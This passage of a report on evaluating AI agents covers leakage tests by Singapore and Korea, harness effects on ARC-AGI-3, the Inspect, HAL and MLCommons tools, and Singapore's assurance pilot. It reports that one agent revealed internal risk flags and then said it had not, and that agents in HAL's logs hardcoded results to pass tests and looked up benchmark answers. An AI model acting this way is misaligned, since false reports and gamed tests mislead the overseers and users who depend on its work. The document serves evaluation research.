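Singapore and Korea later examined how results vary with who builds the test, a factor the joint exercise had not isolated. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. Each task gives the agent access to information that it should not pass on, and none involves an attack on the agent. Both institutes used the same agents, judge model and grading criteria, with ten runs per task, but each built its own environment and scaffold.

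The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely:

| Agent | Who designed the tasks | Singapore's test | Korea's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Singapore | 17% | 15% |
| Model B | Singapore | 58% | 35% |
| Model C | Singapore | 23% | 27% |
| Model A | Korea | 21% | 20% |
| Model B | Korea | 36% | 32% |
| Model C | Korea | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce even when two teams share their tasks. Their figures are more encouraging, since five of the six pairs of results differ by less than five percentage points. The sixth pair, for Model B on Singapore's tasks, differs by 23 points, and anyone considering Model B would not know which result to believe. Nearly all of that gap is in correctness, because the model handled the data safely in almost every run in both tests. On Korea's tasks, it was fully safe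 in only 60% of the scored runs in Singapore's test and 53% in Korea's.

The institutes also counted unfinished runs differently. Singapore excluded 17 runs that reached the step limit, while Korea excluded none. Eight of the 17 were Model C's attempts at Korea's tasks, and excluding them raises Model C's rate of fully correct runs in Singapore's test from 57% to 65%. A shared rule for unfinished runs would remove this difference.

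The study separates safety from ability better than the joint exercise did. The judge scores correctness and safety separately and answers specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). If an agent never sends the email, the judge marks the question "not applicable", and the institutes report how often this happens. This keeps an agent from looking safe just because it made little progress on the task.

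An agent's score for correctness was a poor guide to its score for safety. In Singapore's test of a delivery enquiry with a pushy customer, Models A and C did the job correctly every time but were never fully safe. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, then listed them in its message to the customer, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them.

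### Guidance that leaves out agents

The network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software or a judge model grades the answers. Several of its recommendations address problems that the joint exercise had run into:

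- Testers should score all models in the same way, but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.
- They should tune prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another.
- They should check judge models against human judgments on a representative sample.
- They should number the versions of a test and keep full logs, including the judge's.
- They should start with small runs and read transcripts, especially those of failures.

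The advice to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring is harder to follow for agents than for chatbots. The document suggests using 70% to 80% of tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. With Cybench's 40 tasks, that leaves eight to twelve for the score, so each is worth roughly 8 to 13 percentage points. The document calls the 70% to 80% split a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks matters more, but it gives no minimum for the final set.

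The network's own guidance excludes agentic evaluations. According to the guidance, many of its practices also apply to agents, but agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox set-up. It refers readers with those questions to NIST AI 800-2 (draft guidance from the US standards agency), a protocol by METR, the Princeton reliability study and the paper behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it covers neither half of the joint exercise.

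A first document can reasonably refer readers elsewhere, but evaluators then have to reconcile sources that differ. METR's time-horizon tests use six attempts per task, the Princeton study's protocol uses five, and the network used ten for cybersecurity and one for fraud. Five would be a defensible minimum, since the uncertainty the network measured fell little beyond that. A test meant to establish a low failure rate would still need many more attempts.

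### Are the members ready for common standards?

The members agree more on principles than on procedures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed on eight points at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. These include that evaluators should state their objective in advance, publish enough for others to repeat the test, check the quality of their results, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

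They left five questions open. Members and companies had not agreed on:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- which details are too dangerous to publish
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems instead of models

The last question matters most for agents because an agent's behaviour depends on its scaffold and tools as well as its model. The members agreed that evaluators should test whole systems, but did not agree on how to do so.

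UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how network members returned to some of these questions in Seoul that year. Singapore's institute proposed testing systems in realistic environments and measuring both the outcome and how the agent reached it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as dangerous datasets. France's institute advised evaluators to decide first which results would change someone's decision, then to start with light tests. Each proposal came from a single member and is not a network standard. The network planned to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

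The evidence seems strong enough to support common reporting rules. Testers could already agree to report the number of attempts, the share of unfinished runs, how often the judge wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs, and the pass rate for each type of task. The evidence is too weak to support common test settings, since the best temperature differed between the only two models in the cybersecurity tests. A shared pass mark would also be premature, because the same agent scored 58% in one institute's test and 35% in another's.

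Agreement on methods would also not ensure that every member could use them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling results to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. They argue that evaluators are not independent unless they also control the computing, model access and funding that a test needs.

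The study relies on published documents, so it can't show whether Kenya could have run the tests itself. Dividing the work also has practical benefits. If nine institutes had run the same fraud tests separately, differences in their set-ups would have added to the differences between languages. But a member that can't rerun a test has to trust the institute that ran it, even when the result concerns the member's own language.

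## Inspect, HAL and MLCommons: shared test software, datasets and metrics

If Singapore and Korea had used the same harness, they could have ruled out software differences as the cause of the 23-point gap in their scores for one agent. But testers who share a harness still have to decide what it lets an agent do and remember, and a case from September 2026 shows how much these decisions can matter.

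### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, who can solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on games outside the public set with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

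The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. Models like Astra reason privately before each move, but the standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

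The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. A scaffold normally handles memory, but ARC Prize's harnesses handle both memory and testing.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
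| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. When effort is matched, the gap is 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.

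ARC Prize treats the standard harness score as a comparison of models given the same minimal interface, and the adapter score as a measure of how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The standard score is more useful to someone comparing different developers' models, and the adapter score to someone who plans to use Astra with those features. Neither score measures how Astra would handle customer refunds, since the games have fixed rules and goals.

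People soon mixed up the two scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The outlet had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

That article's headline goes too far the other way. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, retained reasoning and summaries on the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Better memory helped a lot, but the score was still far below 99.9%.

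OpenAI recommends comparing models with tests that use these settings, because they match its own products. Such tests are good for predicting how those products will behave, but if every developer supplies its own memory software, a higher score could come from the software or from the model. OpenAI also sells the interface it recommends. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labeled, which seems the best solution.

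### Inspect: building a test from standard parts

Inspect is a free, open-source framework for building and running evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024 and uses it for many of its tests of advanced models, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR has also adopted Inspect, which AISI now develops with Meridian Labs.

The documentation, UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, includes an example in which an agent has to find a flag hidden on a Linux machine. The test has five parts:

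1. **Dataset:** Each entry contains the instructions for one challenge, the correct flag, and any files the agent needs.
2. **Solver:** This is the part that produces an answer. For a simple question it can be a single call to a model. Here it is an agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its tools let it run shell commands and Python code.
3. **Sandbox:** The commands run inside a Docker container, a software environment meant to be isolated from the rest of the computer.
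4. **Limits:** The agent can exchange at most 30 messages. Testers can also limit tokens, time or cost.
5. **Scorer:** A program checks whether the agent's answer contains the flag.

A tester can replace any part of an Inspect evaluation and keep the others. For example, replacing the built-in agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while keeping the same model, tasks, sandbox and scorer would show how much the scaffold contributes. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. It can also give people the same computing tasks, which helps testers establish what the UK AI Security Institute calls "human baselines".

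Each run produces a log. Testers can open it in a viewer, read the transcript of any attempt, turn the results into tables, and scan many transcripts for problems such as refusals.

Two testers using Inspect can still run different tests. In the flag example, the agent may submit up to three answers, so its success rate resembles pass@3. A tester who allows only one submission would probably get a lower score on the same tasks. The scorer accepts any answer that contains the flag, so an agent could also pass by submitting a long list of guesses.

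A bigger concern is that, when a test needs a judge model, Inspect uses the model under test unless the tester chooses another. Judge models tend to favour models from their own family, so a tester who keeps this default may publish an inflated score. Comparing Inspect scores therefore requires knowing the settings as well as the benchmark.

### HAL: many agents through one harness

Inspect is software that anyone can use. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, also publishes results from tests the team runs itself.

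HAL's harness accepts any agent wrapped in a short piece of code that takes in a task and returns an answer. The harness keeps the agent separate from the benchmark's own software, records every call to a model, and calculates the price. It can run tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts some tests from weeks to hours. Previously, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week.

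*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each on average, but costs varied widely. The team estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on a single web-browsing benchmark would cost about $20,000, so they left it out.

Comparable results were rare before this. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models tested with the same scaffold.

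HAL's results show that the choice of scaffold matters, although one of the paper's examples is weak. On the web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so we can't tell which caused the ninefold difference in cost.

A better comparison ran the same models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research.

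The team also compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. A developer who reports only the highest effort setting may therefore be spending more for the same or worse accuracy.

### What HAL's logs revealed

The team used language models to search the logs of four benchmarks for suspicious behaviour, then checked a sample by hand. They found several problems that the scores had hidden:

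- In eight cases, agents doing web research found the benchmark's own answers online.
- Some agents on programming and science tasks wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests.
- Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.
- On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks, though they might have failed some of these anyway.

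In another case, the benchmark told agents to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information, but the scaffold told them to write something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were not answering, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

The most serious problem the HAL team found was in τ-bench. Its official code included a scaffold that showed the agent a few worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. The team noticed the leak only after paying for a large set of runs, and excluded those results. The same leak would have affected anyone else who used that scaffold.

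### HAL's present state

By November 2026, Princeton University's *HAL* website listed 26,597 attempts, but the team had paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. The top entries are models from 2025, so the leaderboard is little help in choosing between the newest agents. The harness and logs are still available.

The team also declared CORE-Bench solved after a change of scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected some of the grading. The best result on the site with the team's own CORE-Agent scaffold was 51.1%, from Claude Opus 4.1, at nearly five times the cost. These are different models, but the team says Opus 4.5 also did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. A reader of the leaderboard before the update would have badly underestimated what the model could do, even though CORE-Agent was designed for that benchmark.

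### MLCommons: a standard with few tests so far

MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems run AI. In June 2025, it announced that it would develop an open standard for agent reliability with 23 organisations. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, several universities and LNE, France's national metrology laboratory. The group asked what evidence a manager would need to launch an agent in 2026 that could place orders or issue refunds. It planned to publish design principles and benchmarks for correctness, safety, security and control.

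The framework, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It addresses the problem that buyers need separate tests for thousands of tasks, and nobody can afford to build them all. It proposes that testers build a demanding benchmark for a task only when existing research benchmarks suggest that some product is nearly ready. A product must also pass each level before testers spend money on the next, although the three tests at level R3 can run in parallel.

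The MLCommons web page illustrates the levels with invented products that order stock for a small shop:

| Level | Question about the agent | BodegaBot (invented) | InventoryAI (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Might it be able to do the task? | 98% | 95% |
| R1 Capable | Can it do the task? | 90% | 54% |
| R2 Bounded | Does it stay within its supported tasks? | 95% | Not eligible |
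| R3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? | Pending | Not eligible |
| R3b Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? | 84% | Not eligible |
| R3c Robust | Does it handle unusual circumstances? | 23% | Not eligible |
| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack? | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| R5 Reliable | Is it consistent and helpful? | Not eligible | Not eligible |

In this story, the developer trained InventoryAI on the public research benchmark, so it does well at R0 but fails the independent test at R1. Because it fails there, nobody wastes money testing its security.

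The framework's real results are all at R0 and come from other groups' leaderboards for airline booking, retail orders, phone support and running a vending machine. McGregor and colleagues concluded that no product had clearly qualified for a test at R1, although the vending-machine agents might be close. The researchers also knew of no benchmark rigorous enough for the higher levels.

In arguing for research benchmarks as a filter, they accept that an agent can get a high score by exploiting a faulty test, but they treat a low score as safe evidence that it cannot do the task. That holds only if a capable agent can pass the test, and a capable agent could not pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks. A faulty research benchmark could therefore delay the better one meant to replace it.

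The framework also has no fixed score for moving from R0 to R1. Its builders decide case by case whether performance is good enough, which lets them allow for faulty tasks but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

In May 2026, MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page still listed a group working on agents. MLCommons released an agent benchmark that July, but Xu's (2026) *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* describes it as a test of how efficiently computer systems run agents. A system can run an agent efficiently even when the agent issues the wrong refund. By late 2026, the reliability project had produced principles and a testing plan, but apparently no reliability benchmark that a manager could use before launching a refund agent.

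### When the shared software has a bug

Shared software saves work and makes results easier to compare, but its faults, such as the leaked examples in τ-bench's official scaffold, affect everyone who uses it. The HAL team also had to fix bugs in the outside software it used to connect to models. GPT-5, for instance, initially ran without support for its reasoning settings.

Fixes to shared test software can spread as widely as its errors, because users get them when they update. Inspect's change log, published by the UK AI Security Institute, lists fixes for commands that could bypass transcript recording and for log-reading software that missed some samples. But results from older versions remain in papers and on leaderboards, so testers need to rerun important tests after a relevant fix.

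A second, independently built harness can expose faults that all users of the first would miss. Singapore's and Korea's results mostly agreed, so the one large gap stood out as worth investigating. If both institutes had used the same faulty software, their scores might have matched perfectly. Running every test twice would be expensive, but repeating a small sample on different software would catch many large errors.

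Testers who use a common harness may still be running different models. The HAL team found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. Some services that resell model access may supply a more compressed version, which can behave differently. Testers should therefore record the provider and date along with the model's name.

### Training to a public test

InventoryAI is fictional, but contamination was a real problem for SWE-bench Verified. McGregor and colleagues propose keeping parts of each benchmark secret and regularly adding new data.

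Keeping test tasks secret gives limited protection with commercial models. These models usually run on the developer's computers, so the developer receives the hidden tasks as soon as someone tests its model on them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them, but outsiders would struggle to check this. Writing new tasks protects better but costs more.

Testers can also generate variants of existing tasks. In an airline test, a program could change the passenger's name, flight, fare and booking time. An agent that had memorised the original answer would then fail, and the gap between its scores on the old and new versions would help testers estimate how much it had relied on memory.

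Changing a task can change its correct answer. Under τ-bench's policy, moving the time of booking from yesterday morning to an hour ago can change the correct response from refusing a refund to granting one. The program therefore has to calculate each answer from the policy, and someone has to check those calculations. Even with variants, a developer can still train on the same kind of task, which may produce an agent that handles generated airline requests well but not real ones.

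Publishing logs creates a similar conflict, because logs help others find errors but reveal the tasks. HAL encrypts its logs so that automated programs collecting training data can't read them, and publishes the tool to decrypt them. This should prevent accidental contamination, but not deliberate cheating.

### Standard runs and best-effort runs

A fixed harness can also understate what some systems can do. The effect is large on both ARC-AGI-3 and CORE-Bench. El Filali and Bedar report that even small differences in the input, such as spacing or the marker that begins a text, can greatly change some models' scores. Giving every model identical input can therefore favor some models over others.

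One solution is to publish both a standard run and a best-effort run. In the standard run, every model gets the same tools, memory and limits. In the best-effort run, the tester uses whatever scaffold and settings suit the system best. An adopter could then compare the two results to see how much performance depends on the software around the model.

"Best effort" needs limits as well. A wealthy developer could spend months tuning a scaffold, while a smaller competitor or an outside tester might have a few days. Testers should report the time and money spent on tuning and run the final test themselves. ARC Prize came close to this with its two scores, since it reported the cost of each run and used the same games for both.

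For tests of dangerous abilities, the best-effort score should usually count for more. A customer adopting the system needs a third run, with the exact scaffold and permissions it plans to use. A shared leaderboard can't cover every customer's setup, but a shared harness could make it much cheaper for customers to run this test themselves.

### Who would pay for upkeep?

Test software needs constant repair because the products it connects to keep changing. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface, several of HAL's scaffolds stopped working. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 62.7% with Astra, so the benchmark may soon be of little use for measuring further progress.

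Running the tests can cost much more than building a simple harness. The prices that ARC Prize lists for Astra's 12 runs add up to about $358,000, roughly nine times what HAL spent on nine models and nine benchmarks. A single standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, which is more than many university teams can afford.

The three projects have different sources of support. The UK government's institute develops Inspect with an outside partner. HAL depends on philanthropic funders and Princeton University, and OpenAI and Google give it free model usage. MLCommons plans for its industry consortium to produce and maintain benchmarks with partner organisations.

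Each arrangement has a weakness. A government can change its priorities. HAL's team planned in 2025 to keep adding models for two years, but had paused by November 2026. Companies that help fund a benchmark may want it to favour their products, and a tester who gets free usage from a developer could be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. There is no sign this happened at HAL, which publicly lists its funders and publishes its logs.

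Reusing results would reduce the cost of testing agents. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a researchers' newsletter, says the main challenge of the year is organising expensive agent tests so that they can be reused, and recommends publishing results for each task instead of only averages. Researchers can search HAL's logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens from model calls, for new kinds of failure without paying to run the agents again.

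Adopters could also provide money. McGregor and colleagues note that customers often have to check products for their own use, which means many may be paying separately for similar tests. Airlines, for instance, could jointly fund a hidden set of refund tasks and charge developers for each test run. The body that runs the tests would need to control the tasks and the right to publish, so that developers could not pay for a better result.

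## Singapore's assurance pilot: what organisations test before they deploy

A bank or hospital can't learn from a leaderboard how an AI system will handle its own documents, rules and customers. In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to see how organisations test for this. They brought together 17 organisations deploying generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms.

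The AI Verify Foundation published its main report that May. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The applications covered ten industries, among them banking, healthcare and technology. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test all of it, not only the model inside it.

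Twelve of the applications served staff, and five served customers or the public. Most of the applications summarised documents, answered questions from an organisation's own files or extracted data. Only three used a language model to direct an agent, so the pilot is mainly evidence about generative AI.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how organisations test, but not how well their applications performed or whether the tests caught the most important faults.

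### How deployers chose the risks

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Accuracy, including robustness and completeness, came up in 15 of the 17 cases. Rules specific to the use, such as limits on investment advice, came up in nine, as did content safety.

Some deployers started from a full catalogue of AI risks and rated each one for their own use, as Standard Chartered did with the accounting firm PwC. Others started by asking what could harm them or the people affected. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves customers of Malaysian public bodies and utilities, did this and prioritised the risk of content that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. The foundation considers the catalogue approach more reassuring where regulators are involved, and the second approach faster.

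The choice of risk led to very different measures:

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's visitor chatbot | Refusing questions it should answer | Share of refused requests that were within its remit |
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Ratios that compare outcomes by sex and race |
| Standard Chartered's drafts of emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy | Rate of invented or contradictory statements |
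| Synapxe's health assistant | Unsafe content | Points for how well it blocks requests that break its policy |

### Why few testers used ready-made benchmarks

Many testers combined several kinds of test data:

| Source of test data | Cases |
|---|---|
| Simulated edge cases | 10 |
| Data made for the application, either historical or synthetic | 9 |
| Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the application fail | 7 |
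| Off-the-shelf benchmarks | 5 |

The foundation concludes that testers rarely used benchmark datasets except to check content safety in public-facing applications. This makes sense for a chatbot that answers from a bank's internal policies, because no public dataset contains the right answers. But one of the five benchmark cases was an internal tool that rewrites code for software engineers at the company NCS. The tool's tester checked the code against standard security requirements. Benchmarks seem to work when the same standard of correctness applies to everyone, whether or not the public uses the application.

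The participating testers sell custom tests, so they have a commercial reason to find free benchmarks inadequate. Results from both kinds of test on the same application would have shown whether the custom tests found more faults.

Human reviewers and judge models each graded results in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the foundation's text and table disagree on which figure applies to which group). Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which can at best support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%.

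Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, wrote in the main report that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. It would actually take roughly 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

### FinMate: an assistant for money-laundering investigators

Banks use software that flags possible money laundering, and investigators decide what to do about each alert. Tookitaki's FinMate helps investigators with two modules. One summarises the alert for the case file. The other is a copilot that answers investigators' questions by choosing and running tools that retrieve internal data, which makes it a simple agent.

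AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro examined both modules. Tookitaki prioritised two risks. A factual error could lead an investigator to the wrong decision or put the bank in breach of its regulatory duties. An investigator could also misuse the copilot, for example by asking for another customer's personal information or for tips on getting alerts closed automatically.

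Resaro had no real client data, so it created synthetic alerts whose facts it knew. It used 400 of them to test the summaries. Of these, 200 were in English and varied in the number of people involved, and 100 were in Mandarin. Resaro corrupted the remaining 100 with typos, impossible values such as negative ages, contradictions between fields, and nonsense in place of missing entries.

For the copilot, Resaro prepared 300 questions that covered every tool and various kinds of misuse. It instructed the generator to include typos, colloquial language and ambiguous situations, but also to make every question "clear, specific, and unambiguous". If the generator followed the second instruction more closely, the test would have been easier than real use, since investigators in a hurry often ask vague questions.

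A language model extracted the facts from each response, and a program compared the amounts, dates and names with the known values. Resaro calculated precision, the share of the stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that appear correctly. If an alert has ten known facts and FinMate's summary states eight, six of them correctly, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Both measures give a wrong date the same weight as a wrong name, although a wrong name could point the investigator to an innocent person.

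To test for misuse, Resaro wrote a list of forbidden requests, varied them at random and checked automatically whether the copilot rejected them. A copilot that refused everything would get full marks on this test, much as an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. But that copilot would fail the accuracy test because its recall would be zero, so running both tests is more informative than running either alone.

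The published metrics cover the text that FinMate produced. Resaro also analysed log files, but the case study includes no measure of whether the copilot chose the right tool. A copilot that opened another customer's file before giving a correct answer could still get a perfect accuracy score.

The case study includes no scores and no list of changes to FinMate, so outsiders can't tell whether the test improved the product. The published lessons about testing are that developers should build detailed logging into a system from the start, document the system well enough for outsiders to write sensible tests, and make its answers easier to compare automatically. FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom software to read them. Any error in that software could have made a correct answer look wrong.

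Resaro spent about 120 hours on the testing and Tookitaki about 30. Computing cost only about 290 Singapore dollars, partly because another company provided free access to a language model. The main way to make such tests cheaper is therefore to reduce the hours of work.

### CheckMate: benchmarks as a first look

The pilot's other published agent case, CheckMate, is a more direct test of the claim about benchmarks because the tester tried both kinds of data. CheckMate is a volunteer-run service in Singapore to which people send suspicious messages over WhatsApp. Its agent searches the web, visits pages and scans links until it is confident, then drafts a note on whether the message is trustworthy.

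According to AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), the testing firm Advai began with 450 benchmark prompts, 400 from public datasets and 50 of its own. Experts then wrote 386 prompts aimed at CheckMate, and a language model produced 380 more based on them. Advai found the benchmarks useful at first but a poor guide to how robust the service was overall. One likely reason is that CheckMate's developers had restricted what the agent accepts and returns and added separate reviews of its inputs and outputs, so attacks that might work on a bare model often failed. Advai attributed this resistance more to these design decisions than to the choice of model.

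A scammer has to fool both the agent and the person who receives the message, and a benchmark aimed at models doesn't test whether the person would be fooled. But without failure rates for each set of prompts, we can't tell how inaccurate the benchmarks were.

### The four recommendations

"Test what matters" means taking time to choose which risks to test for and how to measure them before running any tests. In the AI Verify Foundation's example, a summary of a colonoscopy report that leaves out the number of polyps may be useless to the doctor, yet a standard quality score could give that number no more weight than any other detail.

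The second recommendation is not to expect suitable test data to exist already. Finding or creating it was difficult in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but someone still had to annotate them before a program could use them for grading.

"Look under the hood" means checking intermediate steps as well as the final output. The hospital's application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care based on a guideline. At first, its tester, SoftServe, compared only the final output with a doctor's answer. It then also checked the extracted facts and ran them through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault must be in the later step. The foundation considers such checks necessary for agents, which have many more steps where something can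 go wrong.

The fourth recommendation is to use judge models "with skill and caution", which is reasonable given how often they disagreed with people in the international network's joint test. Testers should calibrate these models against human experts, keep monitoring them, and use simple rules where those are enough. SoftServe, for instance, used ordinary programs for its two extra checks.

All four recommendations need experts' time, and the foundation warns that organisations underestimate how much. A doctor, for example, may have to choose which risks to test, label the data, check the judge model and interpret the results.

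### The starter kit and the sandbox

In January 2026 Singapore turned these lessons into voluntary guidelines, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They cover five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. An organisation first identifies the risks that apply and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the application's outputs, tests its components, and analyses the results.

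IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. Organisations may tighten or relax a threshold after looking at the failures, but should document the evidence for the change. A team that wants to launch may be tempted to relax a threshold after seeing the score, and documentation helps only if someone independent reads it.

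IMDA's starter kit lists ten "core benchmarks" for situations that many organisations share, such as those requiring knowledge of Singapore's law, though six were still in development. It lists none for biased decisions or data leaks, because both depend too much on the application.

Developers can run some of the tests in Moonshot, a free tool from the AI Verify Foundation that grades each application from A to E. The user chooses how many prompts to run, according to the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. A buyer comparing two suppliers' grades therefore needs to know how many prompts each grade is based on.

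The starter kit leaves agents to future work. Practical experience with agents comes from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues the pilot's pairing of deployers and testers. The sandbox started in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The latest group had 13 cases, so the 30 may include the pilot's 17. The 13 include a hiring agent and an accounting application with autonomous agents, but most are chatbots or other assistants.

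One of the new cases supports the pilot's finding about benchmarks. ST Engineering's AGILTrust analyses news and other media and predicts how people will react. The published case study, *AGILTrust*, reports that the testing firm AIDX started with standard safety prompts but found that they did not capture what "good analysis" meant. A report can be free of toxic language and still exaggerate a threat or play it down. The two companies had to define these faults themselves and build a judge model around the definitions. ST Engineering spent 18 days on the project and AIDX spent 29.

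Singapore has also published a governance framework for organisations that deploy agents. Under the framework, humans are ultimately accountable, and the May 2026 update added case studies from companies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The same month, the government announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Buyers could use accreditation to identify competent testers, but two accredited testers could still measure different things.

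### Health care's framework for agents

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, universities and software companies, has gone further than Singapore in collecting metrics for agents. On 29 July 2026, CHAI (2026) announced a best practice guide and a testing framework for agents in health care. Its working group had to start without an accepted gold standard for evaluating agents, because none exists.

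CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* sorts its metrics into four groups: usefulness, usability and efficacy; fairness and bias; safety and reliability; and business and finance. Many of the metrics come with values from published research. CHAI treats these values as reference points, not pass marks, and tells each organisation to set thresholds against its own baseline and revisit them as its patients and workload change.

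A companion chart, CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework*, arranges the metrics by six types of action and ten kinds of risk. A PDF version with six kinds of risk marks 32 gaps in total. It lists 17 metrics for calling tools and 11 for operating a computer, but none for handling data or handing over context. Those last two types of action matter a great deal in a hospital, where an agent that schedules a scan may have to pass on a patient's allergies.

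CHAI wrote the framework for teams that develop, deploy or monitor agents. CHAI's earlier general lifecycle for health AI (CHAI, 2024) has four stages: planning, readiness for real-world use, a small deployment that measures real-world impact, and large-scale deployment. An adopter could use the agent metrics at each stage, for example by measuring missed emergencies in simulated calls before the small deployment and in real calls during it.

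Most of the clinical adaptations are in the guide:

- Limits on how a patient's data may be used travel with the data, and an agent must decline work the patient has not consented to.
- An identified person approves an agent's output before it enters the patient's record, which shows what the agent added or changed.
- Developers derive safety metrics by asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, and which mistakes an agent might make that a person almost certainly wouldn't.
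- An agent that answers the phone always escalates when it hears a clinical warning sign, whatever else its developers are trying to optimise.

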